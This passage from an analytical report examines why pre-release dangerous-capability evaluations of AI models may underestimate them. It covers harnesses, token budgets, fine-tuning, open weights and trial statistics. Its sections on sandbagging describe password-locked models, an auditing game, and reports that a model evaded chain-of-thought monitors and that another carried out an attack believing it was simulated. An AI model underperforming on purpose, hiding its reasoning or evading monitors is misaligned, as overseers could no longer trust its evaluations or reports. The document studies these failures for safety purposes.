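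Both tests used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test, passes on each new situation and controls how much the model can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories (known as compaction). The table gives scores and total costs at four of the six settings for how much the model reasons.

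| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Memory made far more difference than reasoning effort. Astra did better using the second harness with no reasoning effort than using the first with maximum reasoning effort. The better results also cost less, so spending more money on a test does not guarantee that it is thorough.

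OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI looked for a fault because the score seemed far too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. Developers have good reason to investigate a low score on a prestigious benchmark, but a low score on a test of help with biological weapons clears the way for release, so the same fault could more easily go unnoticed there.

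ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it compares all companies' models on equal terms. But a release decision should use the higher score, because OpenAI offers both settings to developers and an attacker can sign up as one. If a safety test had used the weaker Standard harness, the elicitation gap would have been 37 points even if attackers added no techniques of their own.

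### Better prompts and more attempts

Attackers can go beyond a developer's recommended settings by rewriting their prompts, trying again after a failure, building better tools, letting the model run for longer or training it further. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this an attacker could do for very little money. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available coding model, and a simple agent program, which lets a model use tools and act in several steps. Their main test used exercises from a capture-the-flag contest for high-school students, in which contestants break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. They kept 54 exercises for practice and 36 for measuring the results.

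The study's hypothetical attacker had no help from experts or a stronger model, and could use one H100, a processor widely used for AI, for eight hours at a total cost of less than $36. Within that budget, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline. The unimproved agent solved 58 per cent of the exercises in a single attempt, so the improved rate was above 81 per cent.

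The most effective method was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Simply repeating the attempt also helped a lot, though each further attempt added less than the one before. Allowing more steps within an attempt raised the score too, until the agent got stuck repeating the same command. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it then did better on exercises it had not seen. Longer training made its answers more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts.

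The headline figure partly reflects a change in scoring. The baseline is the success rate for one attempt, while the improved agent succeeds if any of several attempts works. That comparison suits an attacker who can retry freely, such as someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer, but not one facing a login page that locks after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore analyse the two situations separately. Where the target records failed attempts, an attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, by training it or redesigning its workflow, which takes more computing time.

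Results from school-level exercises and a 2024 model are weak evidence of what an attacker could do today, but the method would work on much stronger models. The method depends on quick and certain feedback. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has succeeded, so a program can try, check and adjust with nobody watching. A person growing a virus in a laboratory may wait days for a result and then misread it. The elicitation gap is therefore likely to be wider for cyberattacks than for biology, at least when the attacker relies on automated trial and error.

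### Tools that the developer did not build

Specialists can greatly improve the performance of a model they did not train by building their own agent program for it. Tencent (2026) reports that its security laboratory did this with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai had reported that the model solved 68.7 per cent of CyberGym, a set of 1,506 tasks about software flaws, when run with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Tencent's own system, in which several agents share the security work, solved 84.0 per cent with the same model.

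Tencent measured its own product, so its figure deserves some caution, and its laboratory is much better equipped than most criminals. Still, the model's developer had published the lower figure, which would not have set off a trigger at 75 per cent, although Tencent's would have.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, reviewed techniques that improve models after their main training, such as prompting methods, tools and agent programs. For most of these techniques, a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same improvement. The models studied are long out of date, but developers have known since the first release triggers that models can improve considerably after training.

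### Longer runs on practice networks

Testers also limit how long a model may work on each task. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because every token uses computing time. Until recently, the limit made little difference to cyber test results, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors, and mostly kept failing when given more tokens.

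The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that this changed with the models of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with Irregular, a security company, in which recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8 per cent of its tasks, the models succeeded only after using more than 10 million. These runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

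The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds a little over five points. Testers would need about 14 million tokens to reach a trigger set at 20 per cent, and the trigger would not fire if they stopped at 2 million.

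AISI also runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. AISI estimates that human experts would need around 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

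Neither result is an upper limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says performance would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. AISI also tested a later version of Mythos Preview from the same training process. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second range, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. A developer that tests one version and releases a later one can therefore underestimate what the released model can do, even if its testers did everything right.

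The same institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks the long-term trend, and says this understates their ability. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, just as ARC Prize's Standard harness is reasonable for comparing companies, but it would be a mistake to treat results from either as the most a model can do.

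These findings support only limited conclusions. The ranges are small networks without defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI's samples are too small to give precise success rates, and the institute cannot say exactly how much of the gain comes from the agent program. It also notes that METR's results suggest longer runs may not help with all software engineering. A related method, asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, did not improve scores in the two biology tests where OpenAI tried it.

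Cost also favours the attacker. At $10 a run, a tester who wants ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks pays $10,000 for every version of the model. An attacker with a single target pays $10 per attempt and can stop after the first success.

### OpenAI trains its own model to do harm

Apart from the small training run by Wei and colleagues, none of the methods so far change the model's weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can train the model further. OpenAI took this into account before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to train the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

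OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model of this quality from scratch. They simulated this attacker using the company's best training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, on 264 hacking exercises.

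The comparison models were three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's o3. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for hacking, because the ordinary version almost never refused hacking tasks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level of its policy, so a score no better than o3's would suggest that gpt-oss was also below High.

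| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
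| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The training raised some biology scores a lot. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the retrained version beat the expert score of about 20 per cent. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. Neither helped much with hacking, since the original model didn't refuse those tasks and seldom found anything useful online. The retrained model's score on professional hacking contests rose only within the margin of error.

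Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 per cent of the professional contest problems. A well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

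OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach High capability in either domain, even after the hostile training. OpenAI released the weights after also finding that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

### What the gpt-oss study left out

This was a much more serious attempt to estimate the worst case than the usual check of how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their agent programs were basic, although they cite earlier work in which programs that delegate tasks to several agents raised scores. They also acknowledge that the hacking exercises included no undiscovered flaws in real software. Finally, they did not give the model the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had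 filtered out of its original training data, though a determined attacker might do so. Leaving out the documents may not matter much, because another OpenAI model, trained without the same filtering, scored about as well on biology.

The other open-weight models received neither the hostile training nor the same tools. That made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was, so any error was on the cautious side.

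The choice of o3 for comparison is harder to assess. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and shortly before the gpt-oss release it had begun to treat the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The retrained gpt-oss was level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, so any error in the rating of o3 would also affect the conclusion about gpt-oss. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the tests can also exaggerate the danger, in which case both models would be further from the threshold than they appear.

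For hacking, the margin below the threshold was wider. A model that completes none of the simulated attacks is far from the threshold, and a 15-point gain on contest problems from a better agent program would not obviously change that judgement. An elicitation gap can cause a missed trigger only when the measured score falls short of the threshold by no more than the gap.

### GLM-5.2 and weights that cannot be recalled

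By the summer of 2026, some open-weight models were much closer to the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI reached the same conclusion on its own narrower cyber tasks.

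SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. An attacker who picks GLM-5.2 can therefore mostly skip removing refusals, the step that produced much of the biology gain for gpt-oss.

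Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model showed comparable technical depth on limited tasks but did not succeed on any of the company's long attack scenarios, where GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. GLM-5.2 had difficulty carrying out a long chain of dependent steps. A better agent program can help a model plan, keep notes and recover from errors, and anyone may write one after the weights are released, so this result might wrongly reassure a developer deciding whether to release them.

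Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, announced in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used that time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners and then released the weights, which left others to find any ability the evaluation had missed.

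When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can respond to a missed trigger by restricting the model for every user at once, but it can't do this to weights that people have copied to their own machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the safeguards of a hosted service as largely absent from open-weight models, and a later policy decision can't add them to existing copies. Those copies don't expire, so if a team finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities three years from now, it can apply that method to today's weights.

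The extra danger from a missed trigger on any one release fades as better models appear, because few capable attackers would choose the gpt-oss of 2025 when they can download something stronger. But this doesn't reduce the total danger, since attackers switch only when another developer has released something at least as useful to them. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach the High or Critical level in small steps, with no single release looking like a large change.

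### Whether developers try hard enough

Wei and colleagues think safety evaluations leave out too much of what attackers can do. They compared seven earlier evaluations and benchmarks. OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30 attempts. Only two of the seven varied the number of steps per attempt. None had the model refine its prompts, trained it further or improved the agent's workflow. AISI similarly says that evaluations at typical token limits may substantially understate how close a model is to a dangerous threshold.

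The gpt-oss study answers part of this criticism, because OpenAI did train the model further and found little to gain in hacking. Wei and colleagues achieved a 40 per cent improvement, but they started from a very different model. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and work through long tasks, so more of the same added little. Its failures were mostly in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. The coding model that Wei and colleagues used left more room for improvement, and their scoring gave credit for retries. Developers who train their models thoroughly may leave attackers less to gain from further training. However, the AISI experiments suggest that the newest models gain more than older ones from longer runs, so the gap between testers and attackers may come to depend less on training and more on how long each runs the model.

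Developers also have advantages that most attackers lack. They have the weights, the training software and a helpful-only version, and they know which settings suit the model. They don't have to hide what they are doing or fear losing their accounts. Someone attacking a hosted model starts with none of these advantages. Even SaferAI's professional testers could not complete their measurements of Claude Opus 4.7 because of its refusals. The developer's tests may well draw out more ability than a lone novice using a closed model could (a negative elicitation gap), in which case the likely error would be a false alarm.

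This is a good argument about the typical attacker, but missed triggers are more likely to involve an unusual one. Tencent's specialists got better results from GLM-5.1 than its own developer had published. Once someone shares a better agent program, other people can use it without the skill needed to build it. General-purpose agents may also spread such skill. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American policy institute RAND, finds that tools such as Claude Code can now write and run scripts on demand and are rapidly becoming easier to install. RAND's researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target system. A test that starts every model on a fresh system would miss this.

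Lower prices can also help attackers draw out more ability. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, so the same budget buys about twice as many attempts, or attempts twice as long. Testers who want to match attackers, as Anthropic's policy has aimed to do since 2024, have to keep adjusting for lower prices as well as better methods.

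Much of the disagreement is about which attacker a developer has in mind. OpenAI's attacker, with a seven-figure budget, is stronger than almost anyone likely to misuse gpt-oss, apart from states and large companies. A teenager could afford eight hours on one processor. A developer that names the attacker and reports the attempts, tokens and tools its testers used gives outsiders something to check. AISI says some organisations now report such limits, but not consistently. When the limits aren't reported, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the test stopped too soon.

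Wei and colleagues suggest that testers raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publish the evidence that it has stopped. By that standard, the premise that testers match attackers was fairly well supported for the hacking abilities of gpt-oss in August 2025, because OpenAI tried several methods and the scores hardly moved and were far from the threshold. The premise was much less well supported for the strongest models on AISI's ranges in 2026, because performance was still rising when testing reached its token limit. A score that stops rising is good evidence only if the model is trying, since a model that deliberately held back could produce the same result.

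## Models that score below their ability

The capability argument also requires that the model perform as well as it can during the test. A model can fail a task within its ability because it refuses, because someone trained it to do badly, or because it underperforms strategically. Testers have a standard remedy only for refusal.

### Refusal, training and strategy

Refusals are usually easy to spot, but they lower a model's score when the grader counts them as wrong answers, as happened with gpt-oss on questions about biological threats. Vague or shortened answers are harder to distinguish from a lack of ability. Developers therefore test helpful-only versions of their models, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it evaluated Mythos 5.1 for use in influence campaigns.

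Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that making a helpful-only version of a model by training against refusals may remove only open refusals and leave a model that covertly underperforms.

When someone trains a model to sandbag, they are usually trying to cheat the testers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions. A developer can also cause sandbagging by accident, by trying to delete dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppressing it. The low score then looks like proof that the deletion worked.

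Retraining a model to be helpful-only does not reliably remove this kind of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues retrained two sandbagging models until they refused almost nothing, and neither did better on the capability tests. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden ability by retraining models, but often with training material much closer to the test questions.

A model that sandbags on its own initiative has to recognise the test, make convincing mistakes, and have a reason to score low, such as avoiding restrictions or retraining. Removing its refusals may not change any of this.

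A wide margin between a model's score and the threshold is also less reassuring when the model may be holding back, because a model that can do this well can choose its score. Taylor and colleagues cite 2024 work by van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that a prompt can make language models underperform specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that models can adjust their performance to resemble that of less capable systems.

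The cause of a low score also affects who can use the hidden ability. If a model scored low because it refused its testers, it will refuse customers too, so an attacker needs a jailbreak. But any customer can use the full ability of a model that holds back only when it recognises a test, without a jailbreak.

### Planting an ability to see whether testers find it

Testers can't count missed triggers on ordinary models because they don't know what the models can do. They can work around this problem by hiding an ability in a model and asking other people to find it. Airport managers test their screeners in much the same way, by sending a dummy weapon through the scanner.

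Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform at their full ability when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The researchers can measure a model's true ability by supplying the password, then try to recover that ability without it.

A model can possess an ability without exhibiting it. Under one definition, a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but could not include a French dictionary. This definition makes it very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since there may be a reasonable prompt that nobody has found.

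The experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. When explaining errors in code, the models never regained the level they reached with the password.

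The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model became better than that model but often stayed far below its full ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for weapons and cyber abilities, because Anthropic had trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

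They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This requires a way to check the answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

Some ways of hiding a model's ability make it harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit breaking to change a locked model's internal representations as well as its answers. Taylor and colleagues report that training still recovered the ability in these models, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not.

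*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests a newer method on both ordinary locked models and circuit-broken ones. The method looks for internal differences between a model that is answering honestly and the same model when it is sandbagging, so it needs honest answers for comparison. To get these without the password, the researchers write the beginning of the answer for the model, which recovers part of its ability without any training. They avoid using the password because a tester who knew it would not need the method. Testers of a real model also lack a sample of its behaviour that they know to be honest.

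### An auditing game with five models

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models in their experiments were hiding something, but a tester who receives a new model doesn't know whether it is. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, therefore set up an auditing game. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of three or four auditors had to identify which ones sandbagged and on which tasks.

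Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it. The red team's changes could lower the three honest models' scores by no more than five points. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, to see whether the auditors would mistake them for signs of sandbagging.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The last two columns of the table give their final credence, or degree of belief, that each model was sandbagging.

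| Model | What it did | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a weak model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

If a trigger had fired whenever the auditors' credence that a model was sandbagging exceeded 50 per cent, their first verdicts would have produced one hit, one miss and three false alarms. The miss was Cedar, and the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training access, their verdicts would have produced one hit, one miss and two false alarms, and the trigger would correctly not have fired for the fifth model. The credences are probably too extreme, because the auditors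 needed at least 90 per cent on each sandbagging model to win, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that they exaggerated.

Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because its wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Changing the prompts was no more reliable. The auditors tried prompts that should not have helped, such as Bible verses, but such prompts sometimes raised the scores of honest models.

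The auditors took Yew's ordinary mistakes for sandbagging because they expected a larger model to do better. Yew was a copy of a weak model that they already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. Real testers could make the same error with any new model that performs worse than they expect.

The most useful evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They gave raised readings for Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives and did not work at all on Oak. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on the warning about Cedar.

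Training settled whether Cedar was sandbagging. After the model trained on one correct answer from a test, its score on that test rose above its score with the password. The auditors ran out of time before they could try this with hacking exercises, the only tasks on which Oak sandbagged. They trained Oak on other tasks and saw no improvement in hacking. Because of this result, they lowered their credence that Oak was sandbagging from 93 to 49 per cent, changing a correct verdict to a wrong one.

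In the earlier experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Oak shows that testers can't rely on this. Oak already performed normally on the other tasks, so training on them probably had little sandbagging to undo.

Taylor and colleagues tried more methods after they knew the answers. One was to add random noise to a model's weights, which might disrupt sandbagging more than ability. On tasks where the models sandbagged, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original, compared with 1.04 times on other tasks. A difference that small would be hard to use on a model whose true ability nobody knew.

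These results don't give a general detection rate, because the study covered ten models, including five easier ones in a practice round, and only one team of auditors. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### Recovering the ability without finding the cause

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. One correct demonstration recovered the full ability of both sandbagging models on the task demonstrated, but it also raised some honest models' scores. One honest model, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. An auditor who took that gain as a sign of sandbagging would have a false positive.

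The cause of a gain in score matters less for a release trigger. If one demonstration adds 10 points to an honest model's score, the original score was too low, and an attacker who can train the model can get the same 10 points. The developer should use the higher score unless the model has memorised the answers. For example, after a single demonstration, most of the models tested played noughts and crosses almost perfectly, but their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by copying the demonstration.

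Even a real gain from training may exceed the ability that was hidden. Training raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Suppose a similar model scores 40 per cent on a test whose trigger fires at 60. It would score 53 with the password and 75 after training, so the trigger would fire only on the trained score. That alarm would be correct if the developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers can train the model too, but it may be false if customers can only send prompts to a hosted model.

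Testers can use this method only if they can produce a correct demonstration of the dangerous task. This is easy for a hacking exercise with a known solution. Few people could write a demonstration of how to design a novel weapon, and a developer would have good reasons not to ask them. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.

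Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but someone still has to judge the results, which is much slower for laboratory work than for hacking. A model could also defeat this training by failing so consistently that it never produces a good answer to reward, a strategy known as exploration hacking. The poor results in mathematics show that training can fail in this way without any intent on the model's part.

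The method may also work less well on today's models, which reason at length before they answer. Taylor and colleagues note that training such a model on another model's demonstrations could disrupt its own style of reasoning. The training could then lower the model's score instead of raising it.

Even so, training is the best-supported check on trained-in sandbagging. If gpt-oss had any, OpenAI's hostile training probably removed at least some of it, because that training included tasks close to those in the tests.

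### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

The usual objection to these experiments is that a password is an artificial way to hide an ability, so success with locked models shows little about a model that hides one for its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues largely agree. A locked model follows a simple rule, whereas natural hiding could depend on context in complicated ways. When given the password, their locked models also imitated a model specially trained in the task, which may have made the hidden ability easier to elicit than usual.

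An experiment with very small models, trained to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, tested part of the objection. Some models learned the task normally and acquired the lock later, while others had the lock from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but training eventually unlocked them too. This is some evidence that recovery doesn't depend on the lock being added late, although these models had only 18 million parameters, far fewer than current systems.

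None of the locked models was trying to resist its testers. A model that sandbags strategically might recognise training as easily as it recognises a test. It could then perform well on the training tasks, leaving training nothing to correct, and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

In another respect, planted sandbagging may be harder to find than natural sandbagging. The red team trained it directly into the models, so the models didn't need to think about when or how to fail. A natural sandbagger might have to work this out in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which a monitor could read. In the practice round, the red team trained one model on examples produced under instructions to underperform, and that model sometimes made mistakes that looked obviously intentional. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models in that round, became moderately suspicious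 of the other, and accused none of the honest ones.

The auditors' poor detection record in the main game may therefore understate how well auditors can catch models that must plan in writing, and the full recovery after one demonstration may overstate how well demonstrations work on models that resist. Planted tests can still rule out bad methods. If changing the prompts doesn't reveal an ability hidden by a simple rule, a developer shouldn't rely on it to reveal one hidden by a strategy.

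OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model could strategically underperform in evaluations without giving itself away in its chain of thought or being detected by its monitors. Astra also had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write incriminating things there.

Most of these results came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But a developer can no longer assume that a model was trying its best just because its chain of thought shows no sign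 of deliberate underperformance.

### What test awareness does to a score

A model can sandbag strategically only if it suspects that it is being tested, which researchers call test awareness or evaluation awareness. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research have shown that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. O'Brien writes that a model might exploit this ability by underperforming on capability tests or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

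Developers mostly measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or answers, that it may be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest with the same title as O'Brien's report, reports an increase of about 30 per cent from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview in an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic attributed this increase more to additional refusals and a change in their wording than to any large change in how the model reasons about tests.

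The trend is not entirely clear. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic found more spoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos, although one automated measure showed the opposite and Anthropic seemed confident that this measure was wrong. Counting comments about tests also misses any model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it. In a July 2026 post on its audits, Anthropic says that it chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but admits that this precaution is far from enough. In its August risk report, the company also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

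These findings are more worrying for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A test of whether a model would sabotage its employer is informative only if the model acts as it would outside the test, so awareness of being tested can be enough to spoil it. Awareness lowers a capability score only if the model also has a reason to do badly. Most students, for example, try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. Counts of the model's comments about being tested do not show whether it has such a reason.

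Anthropic treats sandbagging and test awareness separately in its February risk report and its April risk update on Mythos Preview. It discusses sandbagging alongside the evidence on capabilities, and test awareness alongside the evidence on whether the model is aligned.

Test awareness can also accompany a score that is too high, the opposite of sandbagging. Anthropic slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after finding three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Its correction links to a post about test awareness on that benchmark.

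A model that believes it is in a test does not necessarily become more careful or hide what it can do. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of a real attack by Mythos 5. The model had worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

Taylor and colleagues cite some direct evidence of models hiding their abilities in pursuit of a goal, but it comes from scenarios that researchers designed for the purpose. The comment counts in the system cards don't show whether any model has lowered its score on a pre-release weapons or cyber test. Finding out would require comparing the model's score with its score after the kind of training used in the auditing game.

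Sandbagging casts doubt on a model's low scores, but it can't explain a high one, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI says its results on Astra make it important to develop auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

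## What a limited number of trials can show

A model can try its best on a well-chosen test and still fail every time by chance. The capability argument therefore has a fourth premise, that the testers ran enough trials for the score to be trustworthy. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 300 times and fails every time. If the trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the chances of another, testers can use elementary probability to calculate how much this rules out. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards if each trial is an attempted jailbreak.

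### No successes in 300 trials

Let p be the model's chance of success on each trial and n the number of trials. The chance of one failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 per cent, the model would fail all 300 trials with probability 0.99^300, which is about 4.9 per cent. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would have made the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of this equation:

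(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which is about 0.05 when pn is 3. The upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 failures the bound is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent.

The bound is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it. The model may be unable to do the task, in which case p is zero, but 300 failures can't distinguish that from a success rate of one in 200. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that developers could publish such bounds using numbers they already have. The same result is much less reassuring when reported as "a success rate of up to 1 per cent" than as "no successes in 300 trials".

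### The attacker's chance over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1 per cent and k is 1,000, that is about 63 per cent. The table compares what a tester would see in 300 trials with what attackers could achieve against the same model.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 300 trials show no success | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts | With 1,000 attempts | With 10,000 attempts |
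|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

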